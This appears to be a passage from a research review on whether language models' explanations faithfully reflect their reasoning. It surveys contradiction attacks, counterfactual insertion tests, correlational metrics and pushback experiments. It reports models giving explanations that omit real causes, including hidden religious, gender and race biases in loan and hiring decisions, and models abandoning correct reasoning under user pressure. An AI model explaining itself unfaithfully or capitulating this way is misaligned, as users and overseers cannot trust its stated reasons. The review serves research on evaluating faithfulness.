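On CoS-E, eKnowIA proposed about 12 statements per question for WT5-base, slightly more than on e-SNLI, but the model rarely produced them, so a shortage of statements doesn't explain the low rates. The dataset itself may also contribute to them. Narang and colleagues found that many of the human explanations in CoS-E are poor or nonsensical. For example, one question asks what you fill with ink to print, and the explanation for the answer "printer" is "health complications". A model that learns from such explanations may make fewer clear factual claims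 that it could later contradict.

Some of the detected contradictions are also doubtful. One published pair for CAGE is "a stove heats the room" and "a stove heats the outside", but a stove could do both. In another pair, the first explanation is that hope is the only thing that would make you feel hope, and the second is that hope is the only thing that would make you feel fear. The second is absurd, but it doesn't contradict the first. The attack on CAGE succeeded for only four of the 950 questions (0.42%), so these two doubtful pairs are half of its successes.

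### Do better explanations contradict each other less?

Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations do not necessarily mean fewer contradictions. To measure quality, they took 200 explanations per model and asked three raters whether each one justified the answer. The raters could choose "no", "weak no", "weak yes" or "yes", scored as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. At first, many raters chose "yes" almost every time, and on CoS-E their agreement was little better than chance. The researchers then added test items with obvious answers and discarded the work of raters who got them wrong. Agreement improved but remained moderate at best.

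Their evidence is the comparison on CoS-E, where raters preferred WT5-base's explanations to CAGE's, but the attack found contradictions on nine questions for WT5-base and four for CAGE. If the two models were equally prone to contradictions, 13 cases would split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. On e-SNLI, NILE has the higher explanation score, but the attack's success rate is lower against it. The hit rate, however, is higher for the model with the better explanation score on both datasets.

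The four combinations of model and dataset allow only two direct comparisons, because the attack works differently on each dataset. The models in each comparison also differ in design, so factors other than explanation quality could affect the result. One clear counterexample would show that better explanations don't guarantee fewer contradictions, but the CoS-E result is too small to count as one. The data also can't establish how strongly explanation quality and consistency are related in general.

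There are still good reasons to doubt that models with more highly rated explanations resist the attack better. Raters judged explanations of ordinary inputs, one at a time, while the attack searches for inputs whose explanations conflict with the original ones. There is also some supporting evidence from larger models. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could use an explanation from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to predict the model's answers to related questions. The accuracy of those predictions did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanation.

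### No test on large language models

There appears to be no published test of eIA or eKnowIA on a large language model. Jang and colleagues lacked the computing power to attack even the largest WT5, which has 11 billion parameters. They argued that its explanations were only slightly better than those of WT5-base, citing e-SNLI scores of 33.7 and 32.4 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written text. But Narang and colleagues reported a large gap in accuracy on CoS-E, with 82.7% for the largest model and 59.4% for the base model. Results for WT5-base are therefore a poor guide even to the largest WT5, let alone to GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters and is about 800 times the size of WT5-base.

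The attack would also need another way to recognize contradictions, such as a second model that compares the explanations. It currently checks explanations against a list of proposed statements, which works for models that have learned to give one short sentence in the style of their training data. A large language model may spread its reasons over a paragraph and word them differently each time.

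Later studies come close to answering this question. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) reports attacks that make explanations less consistent in models that answer questions about images. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured consistency in the 13-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. They used related and reworded questions but did not search for ones that would cause a contradiction.

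*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for language models that is closest to eKnowIA. It breaks a model's explanation into simple claims and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each paired with the answer that would be consistent with the explanation. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model chose the Sikh guest. To be consistent with that choice, it would have to answer "no" to the follow-up question "Is donating items giving?" This is more direct than eKnowIA, which has to find an input that leads the model to contradict itself unprompted. However, Villa and colleagues evaluated only the quality of the questions, using 20 explanations from a single model. With the best version of the method, 45% of the questions got full marks from at least two of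 three evaluators. They did not report how often the model contradicted itself when it answered the questions.

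## When a few inserted words flip the prediction, does the explanation mention them?

eIA and eKnowIA look for two explanations that conflict with each other. The counterfactual test of Atanasova and colleagues can catch a faulty explanation without a second one to compare it with. It looks for inserted words that change the model's answer but don't appear in the new explanation. Since nothing else in the input has changed, the new answer must depend on those words in some way.

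In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit who plays an instrument in an orchestra. For the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit", the model predicted neutral and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the word "blue" was inserted before "suit", the model switched to contradiction and explained, "A man is not a tall person."

The new label is right only because of the word "blue", since the suit is black. The explanation is still about the man's height, and it is now false. A check of label accuracy would count the second answer as correct.

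### The condition and the search

For an input $x$, the model gives a prediction $\hat{y}$ and an explanation $\hat{e}$. The test inserts a run of consecutive words $W$ to make a new input $x'$, for which the model gives $\hat{y}'$ and $\hat{e}'$. The new explanation is unfaithful if

$$\hat{y}' \neq \hat{y} \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap \hat{e}' = \varnothing,$$

that is, if the prediction has changed and the explanation contains none of the inserted words. One word from $W$ is enough to pass. If the prediction stays the same, the test draws no conclusion about the explanation.

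The researchers' definition of a mention includes synonyms of the inserted words, but their program searches only for the words themselves. One researcher therefore read 800 test instances, 100 per model, and found no paraphrases.

A second network, the editor, chooses the words to insert. The researchers trained it to fill in one to three consecutive hidden tokens of an input, given the label that the model had predicted for the full input. The editor learned which words tend to go with which label. In the test, it receives a label that the model did not predict and suggests words that might produce that label. It tries four candidate insertions at each of four random positions in each input.

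For comparison, the researchers also inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, again with four words at each of four positions. The words came from WordNet, a large lexical database of English.

All four models were built on T5-base, some as one joint network and others as two separate ones. The inputs came from the datasets e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. In ComVE, the task is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense.

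### From flips to failures

The results for each model have three parts. These are the e-SNLI figures for the joint network whose explanations do not depend on the label:

| Source of the inserted words | Instances with a flip | Share of those with the words unmentioned | Failures among all instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 38.85% | 60.39% | 23.46% |
| Editor | 56.70% | 46.12% | 26.15% |
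| Both together | 64.98% | 53.29% | 34.63% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The editor flipped the prediction on 56.70% of instances, and the explanation left out the inserted words on 46.12% of those, so the test found a failure on $0.5670 \times 0.4612 = 26.15\%$ of all instances. The total alone can mislead, because a model that rarely changes its answer but never mentions the inserted words could have the same total as one that often changes its answer and usually mentions them.

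Random words flipped fewer predictions than the editor did, but the explanations omitted them more often, so the two methods produced similar totals. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the explanations omit random words more often because such words are rare in the dataset. For example, one insertion produced the phrase "semi-formal drummer", which a model that has learned to imitate human explanations has probably never seen in one.

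Sun, who used the test in 2026, states that an instance fails if the explanation omits the inserted word for at least one of the edited inputs. If five insertions flip the answer and the explanations mention four of them, the instance still fails. The failure rate therefore rises with the number of attempts, and Atanasova and colleagues expect that testing more positions and candidates would reveal more failures. They also warn against reading their totals as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

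With both sources of inserted words combined, the models failed on 31.05% to 37.04% of instances in e-SNLI, 42.90% to 51.90% in ComVE and 48.62% to 59.04% in CoS-E. The explanations left out the inserted words on 67% to 88% of the flipped instances in ComVE and CoS-E, compared with 41% to 60% in e-SNLI.

Some of these explanations barely reflect the inserted word. Asked "Where can books be read?", one model chose "table". When "outside" was inserted after "where", it chose "backpack" and explained that books are usually stored in backpacks, which no longer answers a question about reading. On ComVE, a model had to pick the nonsensical sentence from "Everyone hates paying taxes" and "Nobody hates paying taxes", and it picked the first. When the second became "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", it picked that instead. It gave the same explanation both times: "Paying taxes is a good thing."

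### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues also proposed an input reconstruction test. If an explanation states the model's real reasons, those reasons alone should lead the model to the same answer.

For e-SNLI, the test uses the templates that Camburu and colleagues had compiled for eIA. One model predicted neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." From this explanation, the test builds a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat". The model predicted entailment for this pair, explaining that one sentence rephrases the other. The method works only if both parts are sentences with a subject and a verb, which was true of 39% to 45% of instances. Depending on the model, the test found failures on 7.7% to 9.7% of all instances, or roughly a fifth of those for which it could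 build a new pair.

For ComVE, the researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation and checked whether the model still picked the other sentence as nonsense. In one case the nonsensical sentence was "He went to a lawyer to cure his sickness", and the model explained, "Lawyers do not treat people." When that explanation replaced the sensible sentence, the model picked the explanation as the nonsensical one and wrote, "Lawyers treat people." The two explanations also contradict each other across inputs, though the researchers weren't searching for contradictions in this test. Failure rates on ComVE ranged from 22.7% to 40.3%. The researchers found no way to rebuild inputs for CoS-E.

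The two tests rank the models differently. The joint network whose explanations depend on the label had the lowest combined failure rate in the counterfactual test on all three datasets, but the highest in the reconstruction test on ComVE. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the large gap between e-SNLI and ComVE in the reconstruction test to that test's task-specific rules, since the counterfactual test produced no such gap. The failure rates thus depend on how the researchers rebuilt the inputs as well as how faithful the explanations were.

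### What a missing word proves

An inserted word can change an answer without being a reason for it. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an edit might shift the model's focus to another part of the input, and an explanation citing that part could then be accurate. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, because he could be sweeping inside. With "greyish" inserted before "building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies he is outdoors.

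Siegel and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful because it does not indicate that "greyish" mattered. But perhaps the word only led the model to interpret the sweeping differently, and the explanation describes that interpretation correctly. Atanasova and colleagues reply that an explanation should still point to the edit, since making it changed the answer. They also expect indirect effects to be rare with insertions, but did not test this. Their reply is convincing if an explanation should tell users what would change the answer, but less so if it only needs to give the considerations the model weighed.

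The insertions can also be unnatural. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that random words often produce inputs that are irrelevant or unlike real data. An explanation that ignores "semi-formal" is less worrying than one that ignores "blue". The editor should make fewer unnatural insertions, but researchers have to train a new one for each model and dataset, so later studies have mostly used random words. Siegel's group had a language model judge which edited sentences made sense. They kept the best 20% in 2024, but later found that many of those were still highly unnatural. In 2025 they kept only the best 5%.

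Parcalabescu and Frank object on more basic grounds that a model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. A test that looks only at outputs could not detect this, so they call such tests measures of self-consistency. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reply that an edit does reveal something about the model's reasoning, because it shows that the answer depends on those words in that context. They add that looking inside a model is not automatically more reliable. One method for reading a model's knowledge from its internal activations often picked up unrelated features. Their reply works well when a model fails the test, because the explanation has left out a cause of the answer whatever the internal process. A pass is weaker evidence, and Atanasova and colleagues agree that a model with a perfect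 score could still give unfaithful explanations.

Passing can even be a sign of a poor model. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the test with random words on 11 open language models, using 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, the share of examples that passed ranged from 12% for Falcon-7B to 65% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, GPT-2 had the highest pass rate, 91%, though it was about as accurate as random guessing. It passed so often because it seldom changed its answer when the input changed.

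### A score that repetition cannot raise

Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model could pass this test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since that would always include the inserted words. This matters if developers train models to do well on the test. An informative explanation has to mention the words that affected the prediction and leave out those that didn't.

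They also object to treating every flip alike. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can flip the prediction, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, even though its effect is far larger.

Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) addresses both problems. It measures the effect of each insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the edit, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

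$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

where the sum runs over the possible labels $y$. In one example, four horses pull a carriage, and the hypothesis is that they are scrawny. Llama 2 gave "neutral" 75.0% and "contradiction" 23.6%. After the researchers changed the premise to "four joyous horses", the figures were 4.9% and 94.4%, while "entailment" stayed at 0.1%. The distance is half of $0.701 + 0.708$, or about 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", so it mentions the insertion.

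The CCT score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). A positive score means the model is more likely to mention insertions that affect it more. A score of zero means a mention carries no information about the effect.

Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2 models of three sizes. They replaced CoS-E with ECQA, which has longer explanations for the same kind of question. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had these results when it answered first and explained afterwards:

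| Dataset | Flips with the word unmentioned | CCT score |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations are the most faithful of the three by the original test but the least faithful by the CCT, because they repeat much of the question and so mention nearly everything, whether or not it affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, indirectly support graded scores. They altered a model's knowledge so that one version identifies the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another identifies her as a lawyer. Both versions output that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. A good test of faithfulness should give the first version a higher score for explaining that she is a researcher than for explaining that she is a lawyer. The counterfactual test with random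 words never did this on any of four tasks.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because a test succeeded only if it scored the right explanation strictly higher, and a yes-or-no test scores both explanations the same whenever neither mentions the random word. Other tests improved when Zaman and Srivastava replaced their yes-or-no verdicts with graded ones. One of these tests cuts a model's reasoning short to see whether the answer changes. On fact-checking questions, its graded version scored the right explanation higher 75.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the yes-or-no version. But no test, graded or not, did reliably better than chance on every task, and Zaman and Srivastava did not try the CCT.

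### phi-CCT and F-AUROC

The CCT requires the model's probabilities, which companies do not always disclose. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues proposed a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which records only whether the prediction flips. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each insertion. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 insertions and gets these invented results:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
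|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction flips | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Prediction stays the same | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The phi-CCT takes the product of the two counts that fit a faithful model (60 and 810), subtracts the product of the two that don't (90 and 40), and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\phi = \frac{60 \times 810 - 90 \times 40}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 150 \times 850}} \approx 0.42.$$

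Suppose another model repeats most of its input and mentions 90% of the inserted words whether or not they flip the prediction. The counts become 90 and 10 in the first row and 810 and 90 in the second. This model would score much better on the original test, because it leaves only 10 flips unexplained instead of 40. But $90 \times 90 - 810 \times 10 = 0$, so its phi-CCT is zero.

The phi-CCT is open to the same objection about flips of different sizes, since it ignores a rise in probability from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues found that such cases are rare. Across their experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original test accounted for 9%.

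Another weakness of both correlations is that they depend on how often insertions flip the prediction. Suppose the first model in the example still mentions 60% of the words that cause flips and 10% of the others, but only 10 of the 1,000 insertions cause a flip. Its phi-CCT drops from 0.42 to 0.16, although its explanations are just as informative as before. Real flip rates can be nearly this low. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When flips are this rare, mentioning harmless words lowers a model's score far more than omitting important ones, so short explanations score better than long ones.

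The researchers' other new measure, F-AUROC, avoids this by keeping the two shares separate. It treats a mention as a guess that the word flipped the prediction. Each model explains itself under five instructions about length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that gives no instruction. Each setting is plotted as a point, with the share of harmless insertions mentioned on the horizontal axis and the share of flips mentioned on the vertical axis. F-AUROC is the area under the outermost line through these points and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

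The model in the example has a point at (0.10, 0.60), which by itself gives an area of 0.75, regardless of how rare flips are. If asking for more detail led the model to mention the inserted words in 85% of flips and 30% of harmless insertions, this second point would raise the area to 0.82. A model that mentions the inserted words equally often whether or not they flip the prediction stays on the diagonal and scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

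### Results for 75 models

Siegel and colleagues tested 34 open models and seven proprietary ones, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They tested each open model in two versions, one only pretrained and one also trained to follow instructions. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the largest open models had more than 70 billion. The team made 20,000 random insertions in each of three datasets, e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE.

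Within each family of instruction-trained models, larger models were more faithful as measured by F-AUROC. Every faithfulness measure rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC was the most strongly correlated with it.

Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size, though they did not rule one out. Their study used 100 examples per task, and the results varied considerably when they repeated tests on the same examples, because the models worded their explanations differently each time. They also counted an unchanged answer as a pass, which favors models that ignore edits. Siegel and colleagues have stronger evidence of a trend because they used far more insertions, always took the model's most probable output and scored models on both kinds of insertion.

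Instruction training had no consistent effect. Much of the difference between the pretrained and instruction-trained versions arose because the pretrained models copied the length of the human explanations in their prompts, which are short in e-SNLI and ComVE and long in ECQA. At a given model size, both versions often lay on the same curve, with one mentioning more inserted words overall.

Siegel and colleagues do not conclude that larger models are better at reporting how they reach their answers. On common-sense questions, a capable model may reach an answer much as a person would. If it has also learned to write explanations that people find plausible, those explanations will tend to be faithful by coincidence. The trend might not hold when a model has reasons that people would disapprove of, which is when a faithful explanation matters most.

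The measures also share some limitations. They search for the inserted word as a string of letters, so they miss synonyms and accept an explanation that calls the word irrelevant. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the prediction, adding another hardly changes the probabilities, so the measures can overlook the added reason. They may also be less informative for stronger models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, including Siegel, argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests of whether a model admits to an influence don't scale to frontier models, which resist such influences better.

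### Omitted causes in hiring and lending

Newer models' explanations still omit causes of their predictions when the edits are more meaningful than a random adjective. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) extended the counterfactual test to seven language models that decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. Models are unreliable at finding edits to their own inputs that flip the prediction, so a separate language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without.

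Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the first case and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision flipped cited religion as a reason.

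This design avoids several of the earlier problems. If a model were merely unstable, its decisions would flip about equally often in both directions, so the researchers counted an attribute only if one direction was significantly more common. A language model judged whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a reason, so paraphrases counted but simply repeating the application did not. In a check on 100 samples, this judge agreed with human readers 84% of the time. It tended to find mentions that the readers did not, so it probably missed some omissions.

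In hiring, five of the seven models favored female candidates without citing gender, and five favored candidates with names associated with Black Americans without citing race. The effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. The study reports only attributes that a model cited in at most 30% of the flipped responses, so it does not estimate how often models omit causes in general. Models also mentioned many attributes that affected their decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast did so most often, and it had no significant unmentioned bias in the admissions task.

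## How often does an explanation support a different answer from the one beside it?

Because an explanation-answer mismatch is visible in a single output, researchers can look for it in ordinary use as well as under attack.

### Early language models

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four language models, including GPT-3. They gave each model worked examples with explanations, followed by a new question. The explanations came before the answers in some prompts and after them in others, and the models responded in the same order.

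One of their three datasets consisted of artificial puzzles. In one puzzle, Mary hangs out with Danielle, Christopher agrees with Kevin, and Danielle and Kevin are both students. The question is who hangs out with a student, and the ideal explanation is that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. The sentences are so regular that a program could check whether each explanation supported the model's answer, and whether both of its statements were in the passage. These are the results on 250 puzzles:

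| Model | Supports the answer, explaining first | Supports the answer, answering first | True, explaining first | True, answering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 47.2% | 81.2% | 77.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-3 | 64.8% | 83.2% | 59.2% | 52.4% |
| InstructGPT | 64.8% | 95.2% | 72.8% | 51.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.2% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 83.2% |

When a model answered first, its explanations supported the answer more often but were true less often. A model that answers first can fit its explanation to the answer, but it can't use the explanation to correct the answer. Asked who calls a governor, one model answered Tiffany, "because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas," but the passage says Nicholas is a musician. Tiffany was the wrong answer, so any explanation that supported it and addressed the question had to include a false statement.

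InstructGPT's score of 64.8% when explaining first may exaggerate the number of mismatches, because the program also counted explanations that addressed a different question as failures. In the puzzle about Mary, a model that begins with "Kevin is a student" can continue truthfully only with "Christopher agrees with Kevin". If it then answers "Christopher", the explanation and the answer name the same person, but the program counts a failure because the question was about hanging out. Ye and Durrett also swapped the two statements, so that the explanation began with who hangs out with whom. InstructGPT's explanations then supported its answers 97.6% of the time, even when it explained first, but only 53.6% of the explanations were true. So the effect of the output order depended heavily on the form of the explanation.

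For the other two datasets, Ye and Durrett read the explanations themselves. On e-SNLI, InstructGPT's explanations supported its answer 98.8% of the time when it answered first, although only 62% of the answers were right. The third dataset has questions about several short passages, some of which are misleading. The order had the opposite effect there, with explanations supporting the answer 91.2% of the time when InstructGPT explained first and 82.0% when it answered first.

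One mismatch from that dataset concerns whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT first explained that Atzerodt was born on June 12, 1835 and Johnson on December 29, 1808. Both dates match the passages and show that Johnson was older, but the model answered "George Atzerodt". Unlike the two-stage model of 2018, InstructGPT did not have to base its answer on its explanation.

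### Newer models without an attack

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to flag safety evaluation transcripts in which the reasoning did not lead to the answer. Across three newer models and four sets of about 100 questions, Claude flagged between 0.9% and 26% of the transcripts. The highest rate was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of its development a text might come from.

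In most of the flagged transcripts, the reasoning was missing or too thin to account for the answer. Only a few contained reasoning that pointed to a different answer. Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning, which may have made the reasoning look thinner than it was. In one clear reversal, Gemini's reasoning first favoured pretraining as the source of some text from a software build system, then shifted towards an evaluation because of the question's wording, but its answer was "pretraining". Santano's scanner probably missed some cases, since it caught 71% of the inconsistencies in a test set of 60 transcripts.

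Some training methods may make mismatches more common. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that image-processing models contradict their own reasoning more often after training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

### Adding noise to the input

Even if answers and explanations agree almost perfectly on ordinary inputs, they could still come from the separate internal processes that Parcalabescu and Frank describe. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the two are linked in T5 models that write the answer first. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words inside the model. This left the words themselves unchanged, so a user could not make the same edit.

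If the answer and the explanation both survive the noise, or both fail, they may be linked. If only one fails, the link cannot be strong. The researchers counted how many answers changed, and measured the quality of the explanations by how much they helped a second model find the correct answer.

On CoS-E, both the answers and the explanations remained stable at noise variances up to 15 and deteriorated from 20 onwards. Results on e-SNLI were similar. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun" up to a variance of 15, with explanations such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun." At 20, it wrote fragments of the question instead of an answer and gave the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger".

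A second test also found a link between answers and explanations. The researchers hid the input words that most influenced the answer and retrained the model. This worsened the explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that most influenced the explanation likewise made the answers less accurate.

Wiegreffe and colleagues present these results as a minimum requirement for faithful explanations, not as proof. The noise test is especially easy to pass. At a variance of 20, the model can barely write a sentence, so its answer and explanation would probably both fail even if they had little to do with each other. The test also compares averages over a dataset, so it doesn't show how many individual outputs contain a mismatch.

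*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) found that none of the existing measures of explanation quality it examined met all three of its basic requirements. One requirement is that an "explanation" that merely states the model's answer should get the highest score.

### Eight rounds of pushback

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looked for mismatches in models that reason at length before they answer. They asked a question with a known answer, then raised eight objections to the model's reply, in random order and without evidence. Some objections only expressed doubt, such as "Are you sure?", while others appealed to the model's sympathy, to majority opinion or to the user's expertise. One was an insult, and two suggested a specific wrong answer.

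After each objection, the researchers repeated the question unchanged. The attack therefore adds text to the model's input rather than making a small edit to the question, such as inserting "blue" before "suit". By the last round, the conversation contains eight objections and the model's replies to the first seven.

For each reply, the researchers recorded whether the reasoning reached the correct answer and whether the final answer was correct:

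| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning right** | The model holds its position | The model abandons a conclusion it has just reached |
| **Reasoning wrong** | The model gives the right answer despite its reasoning | The model fails in both |

Li and colleagues focus on the top right cell, which they call "unfaithful capitulation". The cases in the bottom left cell are also mismatches, and some in the bottom right may be too, because the reasoning can support one wrong option while the model gives another.

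One example is a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. The dataset marks option C, between two folds at the back of the mouth, as correct. Option D is all three of the sites listed. After a single "Are you sure?", the language model Qwen3-32B worked through the question again and ended its reasoning with "The answer is C," but its reply to the user gave D as the correct answer.

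### How often Qwen3-32B contradicted its reasoning

Li and colleagues looked at questions that the model first answered correctly and later got wrong. Their main measure is the share of these questions on which the reasoning was still right when the model first answered wrongly. Qwen3-32B has a setting that turns its separate reasoning section on or off, so they could test the same model both ways. MT-Consistency has 700 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, MMLU-Pro is a harder set with up to ten options per question, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

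| Questions | Thinking | Questions with a flip | Reasoning right at first flip | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | on | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% |
| MT-Consistency | off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| MT-Consistency without options | on | 25.4% | 55.1% | 14.0% |
| GSM8K | on | 4.3% | 32.0% | 1.4% |

The last column multiplies the two before it to estimate the share of questions with a mismatch at the first flip. On MT-Consistency with thinking on, the reasoning was right at first flips about four times as often as with it off, but the model flipped much less often. The estimated mismatch rates are therefore much closer, at 6.1% and 3.9%.

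These products are approximate, because Li and colleagues don't state how many questions the flip rates cover. On MT-Consistency, they recorded 67 first flips with thinking on (a rate of 12.0%) and 179 with it off (30.1%), which implies totals of about 558 and 595 questions, not 700. The totals may include only questions that Qwen initially answered correctly, but that would make its initial accuracy higher without thinking, and Li and colleagues write that thinking raises it. On MMLU-Pro, 40 first flips at a rate of 17.5% imply only about 229 questions out of 700.

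The counts of first flips allow a comparison without those totals. On MT-Consistency, about 34 of the 67 flips with thinking on were mismatches, compared with about 23 of the 179 with it off. If the two modes were equally prone to mismatches, a gap at least as large as the one between 34 and 23 would occur by chance roughly one time in five. Flips in which the reasoning did not reach the right answer fell far more sharply, from about 156 with thinking off to 33 with it on. Li and colleagues conclude that separate reasoning creates the gap between reasoning and answer. Based on their counts, separate reasoning seems mostly to have prevented the other failures, so that mismatches made up a larger share of the flips that remained.

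The comparison may also make mismatches look rarer than they are when thinking is off. Qwen then gives its reasons and its answer in the same reply, so the judge that determined what the reasoning concluded may have seen the answer too.

On MT-Consistency without answer options, the model had to write out its answers, so the high mismatch rate there suggests that mismatches are not just slips in choosing a letter. Mathematics problems may produce fewer mismatches because the final answer is the last number in the calculation.

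### Other models

In all five sizes of Qwen3 that Li and colleagues tested, the reasoning was also right more often at first flips with thinking on than with it off. The gap ranged from 14 percentage points in the smallest model to 67 in the second largest. These tests used a fixed order of objections and a different judge from the main experiment on MT-Consistency. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 69% with thinking on, compared with 50.7% in the main experiment, so the measure evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

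GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes its reasoning in a separate section, had correct reasoning at 12 of 14 first flips on MT-Consistency and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. For Gemma-4-31B-it, Li and colleagues turned off the separate section and asked for step-by-step reasoning in the reply itself. Its reasoning was correct at 4 of 21 first flips on MT-Consistency and 2 of 9 on MMLU-Pro. These results fit their view that mismatches depend on a separate reasoning section, but the samples are small and the two models differ in many other ways.

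Models also differ widely in how often they give in. The same team's earlier study, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), used nearly the same objections on nine models and counted how often correct answers turned wrong. Claude 4.5 gave a wrong answer at some point on 347 of the 664 questions it had first answered correctly, and GPT-5.1 on 33 of 578. So even if GPT-5.1's reasoning remained right every time, at most 5.7% of its initially correct answers could turn into mismatches of this kind under such an attack.

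### Was the reasoning really right?

The judge in these experiments was itself a copy of Qwen3-32B. It was given the reasoning, but not the question or the correct answer, and reported which option the reasoning had reached. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat the task for 100 of the mismatches. GPT-4o reported the same option in 86 cases, a different one in one case, and no clear conclusion in 13. In 100 cases where the reasoning and the answer were both right, it always reported a conclusion, so the reasoning in mismatches seems less decisive than usual.

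The judges can agree and both be wrong. Both read at most 6,000 characters of the reasoning, so neither could detect a reversal in text that had been cut. The reasoning can also mention the user's wrong option alongside the right one. Li and colleagues blame this for the failure of a repair that rewrote answers to match the reasoning.

Li and colleagues also measured the probability Qwen gave to each option after its reasoning, just before it would write an answer letter. Across all mismatches, the correct letter had an average probability of 82%, and it was the most probable option in 83.8% of them. That share stayed between 83.8% and 91.2% when they varied the words leading up to the letter. They describe the probe as covering 12,600 replies, but these percentages come from 80 mismatches.

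Li and colleagues infer that something overrides the correct answer after this point. They suspect the user's suggestions, because the damage was concentrated in rounds where the user had named a wrong option. The probe does not test this, since it measures only the model's output probabilities, not the process that produces them.

Some of the mismatches may also be due to chance. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, and an average probability of 82% for the correct letter leaves 18% for the wrong ones. Li and colleagues selected cases in which the answer was wrong, so their sample would include any wrong letters picked by chance. Repeating the question eight times without an objection would show how many mismatches occur anyway, but they report no such comparison.

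### When the reasoning gives in as well

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found that when a model gives in to a user's wrong answer, its reasoning usually changes along with its answer. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about images. The user proposed a wrong answer either with the question or after the model's first reply.

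When the user included a wrong answer with the question, Mistral-Small-4 adopted it in its reasoning 61.40% of the time and in its final answer 59.63% of the time. For Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the figures were 37.13% and 36.87%. Even with averages this close, the reasoning and the answer could still disagree in individual cases, in both directions. But a further experiment suggests that the answers do depend on the reasoning. On a set of mathematics questions with figures, the researchers took cases in which a model had adopted the user's wrong answer, gave it back the reasoning it had written before the user interfered, and let it answer again. The model returned to the correct answer 79.2% of the time.

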